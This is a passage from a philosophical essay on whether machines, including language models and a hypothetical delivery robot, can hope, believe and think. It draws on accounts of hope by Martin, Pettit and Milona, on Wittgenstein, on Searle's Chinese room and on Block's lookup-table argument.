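Appealing to imagination doesn't fully answer the objection, because the wife might picture the winnings as vividly as her husband does and feel worse for it.

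In *How we hope*, Martin looks instead at what people do with the chance they have. In her example, two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, join a drug trial that has about a 1% chance of curing them. Both badly want a cure. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says the slim chance is what keeps her going. Martin thinks a hopeful person treats the chance as a licence to make plans, fantasise and feel optimistic, and her desire as a reason to do so.

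The robot has a crude version of this licence, since any chance above 70% is good enough for it to take the bridge road. But that threshold follows from the travel times, so two robots with the same goal and estimate would always share it, whereas Alan and Bess respond differently. A closer match would be a machine that considered whether to plan for a slim chance, given its other goals. A language agent can write that an outcome is unlikely but worth preparing for, and then prepare. It somewhat resembles Bess, provided that what it writes guides what it does.

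Martin's account may also be too demanding to cover all human hope. In a review of *How We Hope*, Stonestreet wonders how the account fits a patient who says "I can't help hoping" although he thinks he has no good reason to. If he does hope, a machine could also hope without the kind of reflection Martin describes.

Pettit compares hope with precaution. A homeowner whose builder quotes $100,000 may sensibly plan as if the work will cost $110,000, even if she believes the quote. A hopeful person likewise acts as if the outcome she wants has a good chance, whatever she believes about the odds. According to Pettit, this keeps her from losing heart. Otherwise she might dwell on poor odds and stop trying, which would make failure certain, or she might be cheerful one day and demoralised the next as the evidence changed.

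It would be easy to program this into the robot. On mornings with a queue, it could keep its estimate of 47% but plan as if the figure were 80%. It would then take the bridge road and average 20.6 minutes instead of 16. The extra 4.6 minutes would bring no benefit, because the robot cannot become discouraged and drives equally well whatever the odds.

Other machines benefit from something similar. Many reinforcement learning programs rate options they have seldom tried more highly than the results so far justify, so that they don't permanently abandon an option after a few early failures. But this bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, whereas Pettit's hope is supposed to hold steady. Some language models may also do something like losing heart. In the Apple puzzle experiments, models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size they could no longer solve, but this doesn't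 show that low confidence was the cause. To test this, researchers could give a model the same task with different stated odds of success and see whether its effort fell with the odds. If it did, they could check whether telling the model to proceed as if the odds were good restored its effort.

Martin objects that hopeful people usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try, rather than acting as if the odds were better.

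Meirav's own solution is that a hopeful person sees the outcome as depending on something beyond her control, such as luck, nature or God, and sees that factor as good. Of two sailors who give themselves the same chance of surviving a voyage, one hopes to survive because she believes the gods are on her side, while the other doesn't because he thinks everything is against him or indifferent. The robot already separates what it controls (the choice of road) from what it doesn't (the bridge). But the lottery couple agree about the odds, so a favourable view of fate has to be more than a high probability, and nothing in the robot corresponds to it. A language model can write that luck is on its side, but this doesn't show that it believes so, since a novelist can write the same thing without believing it.

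People may not need this attitude either. In *Finding Hope*, Milona gives the example of an employee who hopes he will be brave enough to report his boss's illegal dealings, although he thinks it is entirely up to him. People can also hope for a good result from a political system they consider thoroughly corrupt.

Milona keeps both desire and belief but requires the belief to influence the desire directly. Cynthia wants a slice of pie and assumes she will get one. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, her desire becomes a hope, and she tries to get the waiter's attention. A despairing sports fan may admit that his team could win, but this belief doesn't influence his desire, and he doesn't bother to watch.

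Researchers could test a machine for this by changing its stored estimate and seeing whether it pursued its goal differently. A robot that asked for traffic news because the bridge might be closed, and stopped asking once it was certain, would probably pass. Milona's revision therefore makes hope fairly easy for a machine that already has beliefs and desires. *The Complex Theory of Hope* (2025) objects that the revision doesn't explain why the belief influences one person's desire and not another's. The essay treats hope as the product of many interacting beliefs, desires and feelings, and holds that no single set of ingredients fits every case.

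That seems the most plausible reading of the disagreement, since each proposed addition describes some hopes well and misses others. If so, adding one component to the robot won't settle whether it hopes. An agent would be a better candidate for hoping if it allowed for an unlikely success in its plans, looked for signs of that success and kept trying after setbacks. Present agents do some of this, but they may persist only because they are instructed to. If hope also requires a hopeful feeling, as some philosophers think, even an agent that did all of this might not hope.

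### Can only those who talk hope?

In a passage that Bostian (2024) quotes, Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that we can easily imagine an animal angry, frightened or happy, and asks whether we can imagine one hopeful. A dog believes that its master is at the door, but Wittgenstein asks whether it can also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. He suggests that only those who have mastered a language can hope, although some versions of the text print this as a question and others as a statement. He adds that the ways hope shows itself are "modifications of this complicated form of life".

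Seabra and Pinheiro, in *A Complicated Form of Life*, explain the idea by contrasting hope with pain. A baby feels pain before it can talk, and later learns to say "I'm in pain" instead of crying. But a child learns to hope, they argue, while learning a language and joining in the life around it, rather than hoping first and learning the word later. They quote Peter Hacker's remark that a dog can want a bone now, "but not a bone for Christmas".

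Part of the difficulty for the dog is representing a distant time, which a machine can do without talking. A robot with a delivery in its calendar for Thursday can charge its battery on Wednesday night because of that entry. Thomas Aquinas thought that dogs can hope too, for example to catch a nearby hare they are running after.

The form of life is a harder requirement. People who hope wait for news, make promises, comfort one another and cope with disappointment. *To imagine a language means to imagine a form of life*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, connects this with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. To understand what somebody says, we have to understand the practices that give their words a use.

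Wittgenstein could take it for granted that anyone who spoke fluently also had such a life, but language models are fluent without it. A chatbot can write about the day after tomorrow, explain how hoping differs from expecting, and end its answer with "I hope this helps". But if the user never replies, it doesn't wait, ask how things went or change its plans. The phrase is a courtesy, as it often is in business letters. Language models therefore weaken the idea that using the word "hope" correctly is enough for hoping, but they don't undermine the point about forms of life. An agent that worked with the same people for years, made them promises and followed up on the results would share more of that life.

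Seabra and Pinheiro also mention a machine that makes a crying sound when somebody presses a button. They write that we would not say it was in pain, because it isn't something that can feel pain. That is surely right about this machine, but extending it to every machine would assume what the argument needs to show. Their account of hope even leaves room for machines that hope, because if people acquire hope by learning, the fact that a machine started without it doesn't show that it can't hope.

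### Forecasts and faith

Religious writers often mean more by hope than wanting something uncertain. In an essay for AI and Faith, Steve Bowman, a member of the Order of Ecumenical Franciscans, compares optimism to a weather forecast and hope to a covenant. He describes hope as trust that God's love is at work even when things go badly, and says people sustain it by keeping one another company in suffering. He thinks machines can forecast the future but cannot hope.

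The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view's long history. Aquinas distinguished ordinary hope from the hope of eternal happiness with God, which only God's grace can give. Søren Kierkegaard thought that hope in the strict sense goes beyond any calculation of the odds. Gabriel Marcel wrote that an invalid who hopes to be well by a certain date may despair if the date passes. If the invalid realises that not everything is lost even if there is no cure, he has what Marcel called absolute hope, which is nothing like the robot's interest in an open bridge.

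Other writers make a similar case without relying on grace. McGeer (2004) argues that being a full agent, with a rich range of thoughts and emotions, means being an agent that hopes. Bugajska (2024), in *Hoping Beyond the Human*, accepts that, if people are only mechanisms, machines can hope, but calls a machine's hope "bound" because its programming limits what it can hope for. She also points out that people can hope for a future they won't live to see, and thinks a machine could do this only if it had empathy and a richer imagination.

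Bowman's essay makes two separate claims, that machines cannot hope and that calculation cannot replace hope. The second is right, and it doesn't depend on religion. Alan and Bess have the same forecast, but neither can work out from it how to live with a 1% chance. Even on the standard account, a forecast is only half of hope, because hope also requires desire.

But it doesn't follow that machines cannot hope, because a machine may do more than calculate. The robot has a goal as well as an estimate, and people can calculate odds and still hope. Even if a machine could hope, calculation would not be a substitute for hope. If a medical program somehow did hope that Bess would recover, she would still have to find her own way of facing the odds.

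The claim that machines cannot hope therefore needs separate support. If hope in Bowman's sense is a gift of grace, whether a machine could receive it is a question for theologians that no experiment on the machine would answer. This does not affect ordinary hopes, such as the hope of arriving on time. McGeer's view sets a high standard, but any machine that became a full agent would meet it. Bugajska's argument about programming has the same weakness as the argument from borrowed goals, because upbringing also limits what people can hope for. Her point about empathy is stronger against present systems, because hoping for a future without oneself requires caring how the people in it fare.

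## Whether the parts together make a thinker

Suppose engineers improve the delivery robot until it does everything on the list. It maps the roads, predicts closures, compares routes and draws conclusions from reports. It acts as if it believes those conclusions and wants its parcels to arrive. When a morning goes badly, it keeps checking for good news about the bridge. A critic could agree that all this works and still deny that the robot thinks, perhaps on the grounds that its symbols mean nothing or that it isn't conscious.

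### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a reader can tell that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories. Searle used "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program has a mind.

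Searle imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to others. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions in English just as well, but he understands only the English ones. Searle argues that by following the rules he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding Chinese.

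A later chapter by Searle, *Can Computers Think?*, gives the argument in numbered steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. A program consists entirely of formal rules for handling symbols (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

The argument is about whether the machine's symbols mean anything, and it applies however skilfully the machine uses them. It is therefore more fundamental than the arguments about desire and hope. A map has to be a map of something, and a belief has to be about something, so if the robot's symbols mean nothing, it has no maps or beliefs, only states that serve the same function. The argument affects reasoning least, because the proof checker Lean can follow modus tollens correctly whatever its symbols mean.

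Searle thinks it is obvious that machines can think, because people are machines, and he allows that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

### The whole room, and a robot with a camera

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

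That last step is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart weighs about 300 grams, but the whole man weighs much more. Searle considers whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

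This is a fair complaint, but the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding either. He would say no if somebody asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, but the rules would presumably produce a yes if the question were in Chinese. The room is still a good reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of understanding.

The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms to connect its symbols to things. Searle notes that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives the symbol for a hamburger, but he can't tell what caused it or what it means. In his view, the robot's connections with the world make no difference unless some mind represents them.

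This requirement seems too strong. A cell in a woman's visual cortex doesn't represent the fact that its signals come from her eyes, yet she can see a hamburger. If a connection counted only when something already represented it, that representation would need its own source of meaning, and brains would have the same problem as robots. Searle thinks that brains produce meaning through their biological causal powers, but leaves science to find out which ones matter.

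An account of meaning based on causes and functions is compatible with his point about programs. The memory cell in the running robot is about the bridge because its function is to track closures, even if a program written on paper means nothing. For a model trained only on text, the connections to the world are less direct and harder to establish.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's argument is about machines that reach the same answers by different methods. Searle stresses that his own argument, which applies equally to every program, is not about this difference. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked readers to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. In his example, programmers pick out all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and record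 them on tape.

Block imagines a machine that stores recorded conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and repeats the process. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

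If he is right, two systems could be disposed to reply equally sensibly to anything anyone said, and yet only one of them might be thinking, because of how each produced its replies. The machine might give excellent advice about a closed bridge without having a map or working anything out, because its programmers had already thought of the advice.

Somebody might object that the intelligence of every machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people have their own even if they owe much of it to their parents. He also denies that a thinker has to work as people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. The table lacks what he calls "richness" of information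 processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles. He admits he can't say much more about it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine should be judged unintelligent by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One obvious oddity is that the machine has nothing left to say after an hour. But Block had already answered that programmers could make a table for any fixed length of time, and that people can't talk forever either.

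Block also estimates how big the table would be. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't trouble Block, who needs the machine to be only logically possible.

### Why language models are not such tables

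The number does matter for language models, because a model with a trillion weights (10¹²) could store only a minute fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Since it usually replies sensibly to new ones, it could at most be an approximate table that retrieves something close to what it has stored. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recommend starting from the sceptical view that a model is such a table and seeing whether the evidence refutes it. The view is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples, even when researchers have assigned those answers at random.

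Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that tables fail on cases they don't contain. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. By contrast, Othello-GPT still chose legal moves when a quarter of the game tree was left out of its training. Yetman also describes a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random.

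Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole scheme, so that every code had a different name while the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model still scored 36%, though it was unlikely to have seen these pairs in training. That is far from mastery, but a model that relied on memorised pairs should have done much worse.

Some critics compare language models to a "fuzzy" table, which groups similar inputs together. A fuzzy translation table that contained "kitten" might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such a system already represents features of its input. That may be true, but grouping words by their letters lacks the richness that Block had in mind.

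Better evidence comes from watching a network change its method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The network first memorised answers, then learned a general procedure for calculating them, and finally removed the parts that had done the memorising. A tester who used only the memorised sums might not have noticed that the network had switched from looking up answers to calculating them.

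The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reviews many experiments and rejects, with some qualifications, the idea that language models are only approximate tables. The qualifications matter because a model can recall one answer and work out the next. Block suggested that a small table combined with a bag of tricks might converse as well as most people. Researchers therefore have to study each capacity separately to find out how a model produces its answers.

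### Believing without wanting

Whether a machine with no desires could think depends partly on whether it could believe anything. Stalnaker's definition ties a belief to the actions that would satisfy the believer's desires if the belief were true. A robot with no desires has none to satisfy by crossing a bridge or by taking another road, so the definition can't distinguish believing that the bridge is open from believing that it is closed.

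Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, similarly holds that we can ascribe beliefs and desires only "as a package". What a person does when she expects rain depends on whether she likes getting wet. What she does when she wants something also depends on what she believes. Block retells an argument from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that somebody who wants an ice cream cone will reach for the one in front of her only if she knows what it is, and not if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease.

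*Decomposing Agency* (2024) separates an agent's goals from its ability to act, its awareness of its situation and its ability to plan. Somebody making tea wants a cup, has hands, knows where the kettle is and can work out the steps. People have all four, but AI systems could supply some without the others. Management consultants, for example, plan for companies whose goals they didn't choose. This shows that planning can serve somebody else's goal, but not that something with no desires could plan, since consultants have desires of their own.

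A better test is a program that only looks at the queue and reports a 47% chance that the bridge is open. In *Decomposing Agency*'s terms, it has some awareness of the situation and no goal. On the package view, we could say that it wants its forecasts to be accurate and believes that the bridge is slightly more likely to be closed than open. But it never does anything to improve its forecasts, such as asking for a better view of the road, so we seem to have invented the desire just to be able to say that it has a belief. Without the desire, the program has information but no beliefs.

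The package view seems too strict. Someone who wanted nothing could surely still believe that the bridge was closed, and if her desires returned, she would take the other road. Perhaps a belief needs only to be ready to guide action once a desire is present. The predictor's 47% would meet this condition, because a robot that wanted to deliver quickly could act on it by going to the valley. But a printed timetable could guide a robot too, so a believer must also update its own information and combine it with other information it has. A predictor that did this could have beliefs without desires, though only in a thin sense.

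A pure theorem prover, such as the Logic Theorist, is different because it has a target. On the package view, we could say that it wants a proof and believes a certain axiom will help, much as people talk about chess computers. *Decomposing Agency* suggests instead that the user supplies the goal and the program does the planning. The prover's proofs are valid under either description but, like Lean, it has no beliefs about whether its premises are true.

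A machine that wanted nothing could therefore still reason and predict. On the less strict view it could also believe, though belief is harder to separate from desire. It couldn't hope, because hope includes wanting, but its other abilities seem enough to make it what Hauser called a dispassionate thinker.

### Arguments from a missing ingredient

Many arguments against machine minds have the form "the machine lacks an ingredient that every mind has, so it has no mind." Cappelen and Dever call these "games of lack" and examine eight of them. The supposedly missing ingredients include a concept of truth, a body and justification for the machine's assertions.

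If someone argues that a machine can't have a mind because it lacks something minds need, a defender of machine minds can deny either that the machine lacks it or that minds need it. Cappelen and Dever also reverse such arguments, as they did in the case of pleasure, and conclude that a machine with a mind must have whatever minds need.

Cappelen and Dever criticise two careless ways of arguing that something is missing. One is to call a language model "just" autocomplete, which is much like the redescription fallacy. The other is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. To illustrate the second, they imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that people have no minds because they can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. The aliens have found a real human weakness, but they have no good reason to think that a mind needs perfect recall.

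A sceptic can reply that some ingredients are essential, and Block's table supports her. The table would answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France, as ChatGPT does. If a correct answer were enough to show that ChatGPT has a mind, and so has whatever minds require, it would show the same of the table. The sceptic doesn't have to say exactly what the table lacks. As Block points out, if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is.

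But she does have to show that the ingredient is essential to thinking without assuming that machines can't think. Having states that are about something passes this test, because a thought has to be about something. Perfect recall doesn't, since people think without it. Whether consciousness passes is much harder to judge.

### Whether thought must be conscious

In 1949 the British surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing discussed this view in his 1950 paper, and it is still common. The opposite view, that thinking does not require feeling, also has an old precedent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that orthodox Christians may regard God and the angels as thinking without felt qualities.

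Searle's Chinese room helps explain why consciousness can seem necessary for thought. Searle imagines his own mind working like the program and finds that the Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him. With English, he seems to experience understanding as well as produce the right answers. If meaning depends on such an experience, an unconscious machine has no thoughts, however well its states perform the functions of thoughts.

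But understanding and the experience of understanding can each occur without the other. A driver deep in conversation may stop at a red light without any noticeable experience of understanding it. A student may feel sure that she understands a proof, then find that she can't explain the second line. Somebody could reply that the driver is at least a conscious being. The same reply came up in the argument that desire must be felt, and here too, anyone who makes it has to explain what the driver's other experiences contribute to this particular thought.

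Philosophers who don't require consciousness usually define mental states by what they do. Frankish holds that basic beliefs and desires are patterns in how a system responds and need not occur as conscious thoughts. He thinks people also have a second kind of belief, which involves a commitment made in language, and that we mean this kind when we talk about conscious beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend more caution in ascribing consciousness to language models than in ascribing beliefs and desires.

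People do some of their modelling, predicting, planning and reasoning unconsciously, so the case that these require consciousness is weak. The case is stronger if "thinking" means having thoughts pass through one's mind, because that describes an experience. A robot could then do everything on the list without thinking in Jefferson's sense.

### How far the question is about a word

Two people could agree about everything the robot does, how its program works and whether it feels anything, and still disagree about whether it thinks. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but seldom say that submarines swim, and nobody expects research on submarines to show whether this is a mistake. "Think" may be similar, because people developed the word for themselves and other animals, whose capacities usually occur together, so they never had to decide which ones thinking requires.

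Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this has come true in one way, because people can hardly describe computers without saying that they search for devices or try to start a printer. But many of the same people would deny that machines think if asked directly.

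Some of Searle's critics told him that whether somebody understands something is often a matter for decision. He agreed, but replied that some cases are clear. He understands English, he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

Block considers the similar objection that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who discovers the trick will stop calling him a genius. They don't need a new meaning of "intelligent" to do so, because our ordinary idea of intelligence already depends partly on how somebody gets results.

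These examples give us good reason not to call the lookup table a thinker. But they don't settle whether to use the word for a robot that models, plans and reasons but feels nothing, because the robot has much more inner organisation than the table and much less in common with us than a Martian who makes films.

Science might still help if human thinking turned out to depend on one kind of process, as everything we call gold turned out to be one element. Researchers could then check whether the robot shared that process. If human thinking were a mixture of many processes, some of which the robot shared, people would have to decide for themselves how far to extend the word "thinking".
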